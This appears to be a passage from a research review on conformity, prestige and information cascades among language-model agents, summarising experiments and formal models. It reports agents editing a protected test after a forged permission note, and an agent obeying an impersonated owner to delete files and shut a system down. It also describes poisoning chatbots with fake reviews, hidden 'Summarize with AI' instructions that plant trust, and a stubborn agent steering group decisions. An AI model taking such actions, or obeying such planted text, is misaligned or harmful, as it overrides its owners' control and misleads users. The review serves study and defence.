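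The size of a group can also outweigh its expertise. In a panel that Huang and colleagues ran, a moderator had to choose a remedy for a phone that overheated. Software engineers had diagnostic logs pointing to a bug, and analysts had customer reviews, most of which complained about heat and battery life. In one setup, the moderator started out favouring the engineers' remedy, which was correct. After five rounds with seven analysts and three engineers, it had switched to the analysts' remedy in all four runs. In the other, it started out favouring the analysts' remedy, faced seven engineers and three analysts, and switched in three of four runs. Four runs of each setup are very few, but the moderator seems to have followed the larger group whether or not it had the relevant expertise.

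### Changes that happen without any peer

An agent that changes its answer after hearing from another agent might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by also asking agents to reconsider without seeing any other answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them, which left 5,200 individual answers to study. Each copy then reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers without reasoning, and after seeing their answers with reasoning. The other copies had no names or titles.

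The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw only their peers' answers, and 51% when they saw their peers' reasoning. Seeing the answers therefore added only about ten points, but without the 37% baseline, an experimenter could have attributed the full 47% to peer influence.

Averages can hide changes in individual answers, so Hao and colleagues also looked at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the copy reconsidered alone. The copy switched to a peer's answer in 960 of these cases (29%) when it saw only the peers' answers, and in another 487 only when it also saw their reasoning. The 29% probably overestimates peer influence, because an answer that stayed the same once may still change by chance the next time, and some of those changes will happen to match a peer's answer.

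The rate at which models change their answers without peers also varies widely, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same kind of questions. It depends on the wording of the prompt too. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. Flip rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each study also measures how often models change their answers without peers.

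Agents that switched to a peer's answer had usually been wrong already. Of the 960 switches to a peer's bare answer, 349 corrected a mistake, 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another, and 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These gains and losses can cancel out in a team's final decision. A majority vote among the five copies was right 77.35% of the time whether they had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, but reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

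### Following an answer and following an argument

The 487 switches that happened only after a copy had seen the reasoning were no better than the others. They corrected 146 wrong answers and replaced 166 correct ones with wrong ones. These may have been unusually hard cases, since the copies had already resisted the answers without the reasoning, but the reasoning did not reliably lead them to the correct answer.

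Hao and colleagues then kept the wrong answer the same and varied how one anonymous peer presented it. They picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and told each model that its own earlier answer had been the correct one.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
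| The answer and general text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible reasoning about the question was the most persuasive message for all three models. Text that only looked like reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely, possibly because DeepSeek detected that the text had no real argument. GPT-4o's high figures are partly due to how the researchers chose the cases. Still, a peer with no status could mislead all three models, and the quality of its argument made a large difference.

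*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that directly varied the sender's status. It used a chain of two agents, one to draft an answer and one to review it. The drafter was usually GPT-4o-mini. The five reviewers included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus, and each had the passages or database description it needed to solve the problem itself.

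The reviewers could solve 2,667 of the problems without the draft. After seeing it, they got 297 of these (11%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of reviewer and task. The 11% average includes many problems on which the draft was right, so it understates the effect of a wrong draft. In a task on writing database queries, GPT-4o-mini reviewed 92 wrong drafts. It could answer 17 of those problems correctly without the draft, but it got 11 of the 17 wrong after seeing it.

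The reviewers were copying the drafter's mistakes. In 77 of the 82 errors that Gong and colleagues checked, the reviewer gave the same wrong answer as the drafter. An extra attempt without the draft did far less harm. On the database task, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 right answers with the draft and 2 without it, using the same number of attempts. Having reviewers commit to an answer before they saw the draft did not prevent the copying. When reviewers wrote out their reasoning, they often cited the correct evidence but still followed the draft.

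The sender's status seemed to make no difference here. When the researchers relabelled the teammate's draft as "unverified tool output" or removed the source, they found no detectable change in how often reviewers abandoned right answers. On one of the two tasks, they had enough data to rule out an effect of five points or more for two of the three models tested.

However, neither a teammate nor an unverified tool has much prestige. The experiment shows that models will follow a wrong answer without a prestigious label, but such a label could still make them more likely to follow it. The clinical chain suggests that this effect can be large. So do Kumar and Chopra's notes, where "the verified source" changed many more answers than "one source" did.

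A message with a wrong answer can also contain useful work. When the stronger model Kimi-K2.6 wrote the drafts for one set of questions, its wrong drafts lowered reviewers' scores by 23 points on questions the reviewers could solve alone, but raised them by 19 points on questions they could not. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the reviewer found it.

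### Newer models and real peers

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and other models that developers have since replaced. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on pictures of geometric and physical puzzles. A program drew each picture and computed the correct answer. Each model answered an open question, then answered it again after seeing real answers from other models, a unanimous answer from three invented peers, or no peer answers.

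The table shows six of the ten models. Each figure is the percentage-point change caused by the peers, after subtracting the changes that happened without them.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, real peers | Wrong answers corrected, real peers | Right answers abandoned, unanimous peers | Wrong answers corrected, unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 77.0 |
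| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 78.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 16.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 | 27.5 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.8 | 32.7 | 61.3 | 84.4 |

With real peers, five of the ten models showed no clear tendency to abandon right answers, and the effect exceeded ten percentage points only in GPT-5.6 Luna. All ten corrected some of their mistakes. The same models often abandoned right answers much more readily when a user disagreed. When a user asserted a false answer without support, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned right answers 66 percentage points more often than it did unprompted, compared with 9 points for real peers. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

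Real peers put less pressure on a model than these figures might suggest, because they often disagree with one another. When a model has the right answer, some of its peers probably have it too. When peers were unanimous, all ten models abandoned more right answers, with increases of 10 to 61 points.

Giving way to a unanimous group can be reasonable. If three independent sources, each right 60% of the time, agree on one answer to a two-answer question, a model that prefers the other answer should switch unless it is more than 77% confident. The ten models got between 41% and 69% of the benchmark's other questions right, so many of them had good reason to yield. This reason is weaker if the peers tend to make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

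Agents with tools can check a peer's claim, which is better than deciding how much to trust it. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave teams of three agents a shared message board and seven software-repair tasks. Each task contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents were not supposed to edit the test. Some teams consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and others of Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

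When an agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually checked the relevant file themselves before endorsing it or changing course. In one example, Sol noticed that the test contradicted the task. Fable confirmed this, then warned the others not to touch the test and reported the problem to a human. Gemini checked it again before the team finished. The mixed teams found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs and the all-Sol teams in 14 of 21, but this difference could be due to chance.

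Nobody planted a false claim on the message board, so the experiment doesn't show how often checking would have caught one. Checking was also easy, since a claim about a line of code takes one command to verify. Some teams' instructions warned them never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission, which may have made them more careful in general.

In related tests, Zhang told agents working alone that another agent had edited the protected test. None of them followed its example in 104 runs, whereas a forged note of permission from a "principal" led to an edit in 3 of 52 runs. For these models, a claim of rank worked somewhat more often than a peer's example, but still rarely.

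### What a weaker model gains by listening

Teaching agents to ignore one another would prevent some of these errors but cause others. In the review experiment, hiding wrong drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2 to 11 points, depending on the task, while hiding correct drafts lowered it by 21 to 25 points.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, measured the benefit in debates between two copies of one model and a third agent running a different model. All three answered separately, read one another's full responses and revised their answers over four rounds. The researchers subtracted the improvement in debates between three copies of the same model to remove the effect of simply thinking again.

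A weaker model benefits when it is wrong, its peer is right and it accepts the correction. Its gain should therefore depend on how much more accurate the peer is and on how often it takes up the peer's correct answers:

gain ≈ peer's advantage in accuracy × rate of uptake

The rate of uptake is how often the weaker model corrects itself when it started wrong and its peer started right. The relation is partly true by construction, so the researchers tested it on new pairings. They kept the small model Qwen-7B, which solved 58.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and changed its partner.

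| Partner | Partner's accuracy alone | Qwen's rate of uptake | Predicted gain | Qwen's gain after one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.8% | 62% | 6.6 points | 7.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2% | 60% | 15.1 | 16.9 |

*The predictions come from a line fitted to nine other pairings, using the rate of uptake measured with the other partner.*

Qwen would have missed out on all 16.9 points if it had ignored GPT-OSS, and on roughly half of them if it had accepted half as many corrections. Yet it accepted correct answers from the much better partner no more often than from the slightly better one. Either Qwen could not detect how good its partners were, or that information did not affect how often it accepted their answers.

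An agent can often accept a teammate's correct answers and still gain little from debate. On another set of questions, two copies of Gemma debated with Qwen, which was 11 points less accurate. Gemma accepted Qwen's correct answers 62.5% of the time, about as often as Qwen had accepted Gemma's. But Qwen also persuaded Gemma to abandon correct answers, and the net gain was only 1.2 points.

A strong partner can mislead a model through the same influence that makes it useful. Nilayam and colleagues repeated the mathematics debates after telling GPT-OSS to defend a plausible wrong answer. Qwen gave up only 6% of its right answers after one exchange, perhaps because it could follow the working and find mistakes. By the fourth round, though, its accuracy was 6.2 points lower than in debates among copies of itself, whereas with an honest GPT-OSS it had been 21.4 points higher.

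Even the honest debates were an inefficient way to use a strong model. Across nine pairings with a more accurate partner, a full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to that partner. In the five settings where the researchers could make a full comparison, the majority answer never did better than the influential partner's best round.

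## How one trusted error spreads through many models

Asking many models improves on asking one only if their mistakes differ. Suppose that five judges each get 70% of two-answer questions right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong, which has a probability of

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 ≈ 0.16

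If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong about 16% of the time. With 25 such judges, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. But if everyone defers to one source that is also right 70% of the time, the group is wrong 30% of the time, whatever its size. Deferring to a source that is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than the vote of five, but less accurate than the vote of 25.

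### How a cascade starts

A group can end up following one or two members without anyone intending it. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this happens when people choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. In an information cascade, as this is called, later choosers ignore their own evidence and copy the earlier choices.

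Suppose agents take turns saying whether Ophelia orbits Uranus or Saturn, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first agent follows its clue. If the second agent's clue disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we assume it follows its own clue too. Now suppose both say Saturn. A third agent will say Saturn even if its clue points to Uranus, because two clues against one leave Saturn 70% likely. Its answer therefore reveals nothing about its clue, so the fourth agent is in the same position, and so is every agent after it.

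If each clue is right with probability 0.7, two in a row are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. A cascade of a thousand agents answering in turn is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%, which is about the same error rate as a majority vote among five independent agents.

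Prestige can start a cascade after a single answer. If each agent's own clue is right 70% of the time, but the others believe that the first agent, a "senior reviewer", is right 90% of the time, an agent whose clue disagrees with the reviewer should still give the reviewer's answer a probability of 0.79. Everyone therefore follows the reviewer. The group is wrong 10% of the time if the reviewer is as accurate as they believe, but 30% of the time if the reviewer is no better than the rest.

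*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents also fall into a cascade after a finite number of turns if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave their own earlier judgment too little weight, so real models may fall into a cascade sooner.

### How repeated averaging favours a hub

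Agents in a debate revise their answers several times. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model in which each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and other agents' estimates. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that, under mild conditions, the agents all end up with the same estimate, a weighted average of their starting ones. An agent's influence is its weight in that final average.

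In this example, one of five agents is a hub. The other four each give a weight of 0.5 to the hub's estimate and 0.5 to their own. The hub gives 0.9 to its own estimate and 0.025 to each of the others. The hub's first estimate is 10 too high, and the other four agents' first estimates are correct.

| Round | Hub's error | Each other agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 7 |
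| 3 | 8.44 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 8.38 | 8.12 |
| Eventually | 8.33 | 8.33 |

Four correct agents have removed only a sixth of the hub's error. To find the influence of each agent directly, call the hub's share h and each other agent's share a. One more round can't change the final estimate, so the shares must satisfy

h = 0.9h + 4(0.5a)

This gives a = h/20. Since the shares add up to 1, h is 5/6 and a is 1/24.

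*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the effect on accuracy. If the agents' starting errors are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the group's error is one agent's variance multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. Here the sum is (5/6)² + 4(1/24)², or about 0.70. With equal shares it would be 5(1/5)², or 0.20. The five agents are therefore only about as accurate as 1.4 independent agents with equal shares.

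Adding agents barely reduces the variance. If the hub divides the same 0.1 among a thousand others, it still has 5/6 of the influence, and the variance stays above 0.69. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson found that large groups of this kind reach the truth if and only if every agent's share of the influence shrinks toward zero as the group grows. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes a form of equality among agents that makes learning very likely.

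Influence also passes from one agent to another. In *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025), an agent is influential when influential agents listen to it. If our hub put all of the 0.1 weight it gives to other agents on just one of them, that agent would have a sixth of the influence and the other three would have none.

Whether the hub's influence is misplaced depends on its accuracy. A share of 5/6 would be exactly right if the hub's error variance were one-twentieth that of each of the other agents. That share would still be better than equal shares if the hub's variance were below about 23% of the others', but above that, equal shares would be better.

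### An agent that never changes its mind

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, cite evidence that plain averaging describes groups of language models poorly. They use a later model that allows for stubbornness:

new opinion = γ × starting opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of peers' opinions]

Here γ measures how strongly an agent holds to its starting opinion, and α measures how much it resists its peers in each round. Abedini and colleagues report that this model closely matched how groups of language models behaved in their experiments.

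If one agent never changes its opinion and the others have no lasting attachment to their starting opinions, everyone eventually adopts the stubborn agent's opinion, even if that agent is neither competent nor well regarded. In the example above, even a minor agent, to which the hub gives a weight of only 0.025, could eventually bring everyone to its opinion this way. But the hub would move only about a fifth of the way in ten rounds, and would need about 32 to get halfway. In a debate of four rounds, the weights that agents give one another matter much more than this long-run result suggests.

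When ordinary agents keep some attachment to their starting opinions, the stubborn agent's position in the network matters. Suppose four ordinary agents each settle on an opinion that is 20% their own starting view and 80% the average opinion of the peers they hear from. By Abedini and colleagues' formulas, a stubborn fifth agent determines 84% of the group's final average opinion if everyone communicates through it, 60% if everyone talks to everyone, and 46% if everyone communicates through one of the ordinary agents. In a very large group, these shares approach 80%, zero and zero.

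In this model, prestige only means that peers give an agent's views more weight, and a stubborn hub can sway the group without that extra weight. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that titled agents gained influence largely by keeping to their own view. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release about the research, gives the example of an open network in which one company sets up its agent to push a group decision in the company's favor. The agent could do this through ordinary messages, without changing other agents' instructions.

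### When being copied is the reason to be copied

These models fix the weights in advance, whereas prestige can grow through copying itself. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, modelled a population in which learners choose role models one after another. A learner's chance of choosing a given person is proportional to

α × success + (1 − α) × number of learners who have already chosen that person

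Here α is the weight on success. The process is like drawing coloured balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour. A colour that comes up early, even by luck, becomes more likely to come up again.

In this model, prestige makes the outcome more random, as if the population were smaller, but it does not favour bad behaviours over good ones. With 1,000 people, reducing the weight on success from 100% to 1% makes chance matter as much as it would among 11 people.

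Suppose one person in a population of 1,000 has a new behaviour with a success advantage of 0.5%. By Egozi and Ram's formulas, the behaviour eventually takes over the population about 1% of the time if learners consider only success. If learners give success a weight of just 1%, it takes over about 0.1% of the time, almost the same as a behaviour with no advantage. Strong prestige speeds up the takeovers that do occur.

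Popularity can still be a useful guide. In another simulation, Egozi and Ram let each learner give popularity the best weight for its position in the queue. Later learners relied more on how many people had chosen each role model, and their error settled at 0.046, compared with more than 0.74 when the weight was fixed. However, the simulation calculated the best weights using the ideal behaviour, which real learners don't know.

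Nakata and colleagues simulated 100 people choosing between two equally good behaviours. In one version, ten people had permanently high prestige. In the other, a person's prestige was the number of times others had copied them. When each person had a 1% chance of changing behaviour at random in each round, neither behaviour stayed dominant in the version with permanent prestige. One usually did when prestige depended on copying, but the majority could reverse abruptly. When people followed prestige strongly, more than 80% of the group sometimes switched in a single round.

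These reversals happened because nearly everyone had come to copy the same person, so one random change by that person changed the whole group. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to how unequal prestige became, and suggest that permanent prestige would have a similar effect if it were just as unequal. Neither simulation used language models, so they show what prestige can do to a population but not how often AI agents behave this way.

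### AI populations that copy without prestige

Most of the evidence from large groups of AI agents concerns only copying. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Other groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations for each song. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and eight saw them sorted by popularity.

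Groups that saw the counts ended up with different hits, even though they had the same model and songs. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted condition predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent group did. With random order, this was true of 12 models but not of people.

People's choices moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no consistent correction, and their average change was close to zero when titles were sorted. More capable models followed the popularity counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when titles were sorted. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics. The counts also measured the popularity of the songs, not the prestige of the agents recommending them.

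Agents copied one another outside the laboratory too. In June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test found that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to leave questions and answers for later agents. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the edits of 1,201 usernames. When agents joined a page they had not edited before, they chose among recently edited pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the last 100 edits, so a page with a fifth of those edits attracted about a fifth of the choices.

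De Marzo and colleagues could separate current visibility from past popularity because old edits dropped off the list. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one. Among equally visible pages, a few previous writers roughly doubled the chance, but many more made no further difference. A large following is a standard cue of prestige, but it had little effect on these agents. The researchers' simulations, which did not include prestige, reproduced the main patterns.

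The agents copied wording in a similar way. An agent that saw only "#4" used for the fourth question on a page wrote "R4" instead just 5% of the time. When the majority usage on the page conflicted with recent usage elsewhere, agents followed the page's majority 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer the population, including on what the right answer is. Their analysis supports this for page choice, names and wording, where copying is often useful, but they did not measure how often agents copied false answers.

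Sharing messages can greatly improve agents' performance. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents the same mathematical functions to predict and an optional message board. The average score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, out of 1. But the agents could share exact measurements, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would handle a peer's mistake.

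Agents may also copy too often, or copy the wrong peers. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b search a grid for the point with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, each agent chose a point after seeing the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The prompt identified these neighbours only by number.

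| Searchers | Choices close to a neighbour's previous choice | Correlation between an individual's copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| Two statistical search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

The agents copied more than people did, but their copying was less closely related to payoff. The statistical programs copied nearly as often as the agents and found better points, so frequent copying was not itself the problem. The agents' copying rate was higher than people's partly because He and colleagues also counted an agent as copying its neighbours when it stayed still after the agents had gathered in one place.

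Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a logic puzzle with a correct answer, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. For each of 100 human groups that had discussed the puzzle, Shao set up a group of DeepSeek agents and gave each agent one participant's initial answer. The agents then worked on the puzzle with their peers' messages either visible or hidden.

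| Mode of the model | Peers' messages | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, messages doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but increased the share that agreed on a wrong one almost sevenfold. Unanimous groups were wrong 15% of the time with messages hidden and 37% of the time with messages visible, so unanimity became weaker evidence of a correct answer. Messages did not make reasoning groups more likely to agree on the right answer. The agents represented ordinary participants without expert titles, so these changes occurred without prestige.

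### Adding an expert to the group

The "Mandela effect" is a false memory that many people share, such as the belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a similar effect in 13 models, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone and then again after reading a discussion in which other agents supported a wrong answer.

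In one version, the other agents had no assigned roles. In the second, one agent introduced the error, another invented supporting details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert and used academic jargon, and a fifth expressed doubts before giving in. This is the only AI population study described here in which an agent claimed expert status.

| Model | Right answers lost after a discussion without roles | After a discussion with roles |
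|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.6% | 47.8% |

The version with roles caused larger losses in nine of the 13 models and smaller losses in the other four. Xu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only exception, but their figures also show smaller losses for Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen models. We can't attribute the extra losses to the expert, because the invented details and the doubter's change of mind could also have made the false answer more convincing. Removing only the expert's claim to authority would isolate its effect.

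The experiment also suggests how an error might outlast the discussion that produced it. Xu and colleagues had models summarise the discussion without roles and then answer with only that summary as memory. GPT-5 lost 3% of its right answers, down from 27%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still lost 49%, down from 53%. An agent that saves such summaries could carry the error into later tasks.

### Errors that models share without contact

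Models can make the same mistake without reading one another's messages, because copies of one model have the same weights and different models learn from much of the same text. In an extreme example from He and colleagues' search experiment, agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases before seeing any results, so a group of 16 usually learned no more from its first round than one agent would have. Adding one sentence that told agents to start at a random point raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100.

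The reasoning groups in Shao's experiment also agreed when their agents couldn't see one another's messages, and every group that agreed under that condition was right. In another test, Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Almost all the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. The agents could see one another's messages in that test, so we can't tell how much of the error they shared from the start and how much spread through discussion.

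Shared errors limit what a group can gain even when every agent has equal influence. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the variance of the average of n agents is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

times one agent's variance. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents have a variance of 0.60, compared with 0.20 if their errors were independent, and no number of agents can reduce it below 0.50. If the five agents also follow the hub in the earlier example, it rises to 0.85.

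Using different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If a false claim appears widely in training data, models from several companies may all have learned it. In the experiments by He and by Shao, each group consisted of copies of one model, so the results do not show how much mixing models would help.

Similar training can teach models to trust the same kinds of source. Schuster and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured institutions over individuals. Five such models could search the web separately, find the same false page published under an official-looking name, and return the same wrong answer. Hiding their messages from one another would not prevent this, because the error comes from the page they all read.

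## How false credentials can be used to exploit trust

If models believe pages with official-looking names, people have a reason to publish fake ones. The "verified source" in Kumar and Chopra's notes was in effect a forgery, because nobody had verified anything. It cost nothing to make and overturned many right answers.

Forgery also changes how much a label is worth. Suppose a label is genuine with probability q, genuine sources are right with probability r, and forgers tell the truth with probability f. The label's effective reliability is then

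qr + (1 − q)f

Suppose the astronomy blog's genuine posts are right 90% of the time, but one in five posts under its name comes from a forger who tells the truth 10% of the time. The reliability of the blog's name is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A reader who was 80% confident that Ophelia orbits Uranus, and then reads a post that says Saturn, should drop to 58% confidence and keep the original answer. The forger benefits if the reader doesn't know about the forgeries, because that reader will still treat the name as 90% reliable, drop to 31% and switch to Saturn.

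For this reader, the blog's name is no longer worth following once forgeries make up more than an eighth of the posts. If they make up half, the name carries no information. The forgeries also hurt the honest blog, because readers who know about them will discount its correct posts.

Forgers also choose their subjects. Suppose only ten of 1,000 posts under the blog's name are forgeries, but all ten are about a new telescope, and the blog has written just two genuine posts about it. For posts about the telescope, q is 2/12 and the effective reliability is about 0.23. A reader who checked the blog's overall record would find it excellent but could still be badly misled about the telescope.

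### Believing a claim and obeying an instruction

A false credential can lead a model to believe a claim or carry out an instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test involving instructions, in which a person took the display name of an agent's owner. In one channel, the agent checked the account's ID, noticed the mismatch and refused to cooperate. In another, it accepted the name as authority to give orders and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access.

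Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one also instructs the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeys, the company gains a false credential that could affect what the assistant believes in later conversations. The buttons were in real use, but finding them does not show how often they worked.

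Researchers have also used false citations to get round models' safety training.

### The wristband that did not exist

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how to get chatbots to recommend an imaginary product. According to Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, which carries CCTV's report, an industry insider made up a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. A commercial program wrote promotional articles about it, and the insider published two. Two hours later, a chatbot asked about Apollo-9 used one of those articles as its source, repeating the invented features and saying the wristband suited older people.

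This first result is not evidence of deference to prestige, because the articles came from an ordinary account and were the only source on Apollo-9. The chatbot should still have doubted the claim about quantum sensors.

Over three days, the insider published 11 articles disguised as eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and a user's review. The insider then asked for a health wristband recommendation without naming a product, and two chatbots placed Apollo-9 high on their lists, alongside real products.

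Eleven favorable reviews by one author should count as one review. If reviews are right 60% of the time, one favorable review multiplies the odds that the product is good by 1.5, but a reader who mistook the eleven for independent reviews would multiply the odds by about 86.

CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many others didn't recommend the wristband. It also did not test the same number of articles without the invented experts, so we can't tell whether the experts mattered. Schuster and colleagues' experiments suggest that repetition alone might have been enough to produce the recommendations.

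According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later reported that the product was not real. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in the article, thinks models are easiest to manipulate on niche topics with little data. This is because a few forgeries can outnumber the genuine sources on such topics, as the telescope example shows.

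The demonstration was staged, but companies do sell such services. China Media Project (2026) reports that three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and that one provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year. The work can be honest, as when a provider rewrites accurate material so that chatbots pick it up. The Star mentions a boiler manufacturer that bought a six-month package and ranked first when people asked AI assistants for recommended brands. Its boilers were real products, which may or may not have deserved that ranking.

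One seller told CCTV that businesses all hope others won't use "AI poisoning" while they do it themselves. Each business that does it benefits from readers' trust in reviews and lowers q for everybody.

### Copies of known outlets

A forger can also exploit the reputation of an existing source. Liao and Cao's laboratory work showed that changing only the masthead can change a model's judgement of an article. A similar case involving a deployed chatbot emerged in July 2026. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When asked about the story, Meta AI attributed it to a report by *Le Point* and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

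The question was part of a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. As NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes, they took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and to the main search engines.

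The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if its opening, body and conclusion were all correct, so the remaining quarter includes mixed answers such as Meta AI's. The chatbots left a story completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though a page of search results passed if it contained a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically.

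The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked a majority of the stories overall, but they failed to challenge a story more often than the ordinary results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, because it produced no summary for the rest. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

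Some chatbots examined where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. This looks better than Ashkinaze's result, in which models hardly distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones, but a chatbot with web access can also look for a fact-check. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack that found AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Claude also cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, although this does not show that the sites caused the failures.

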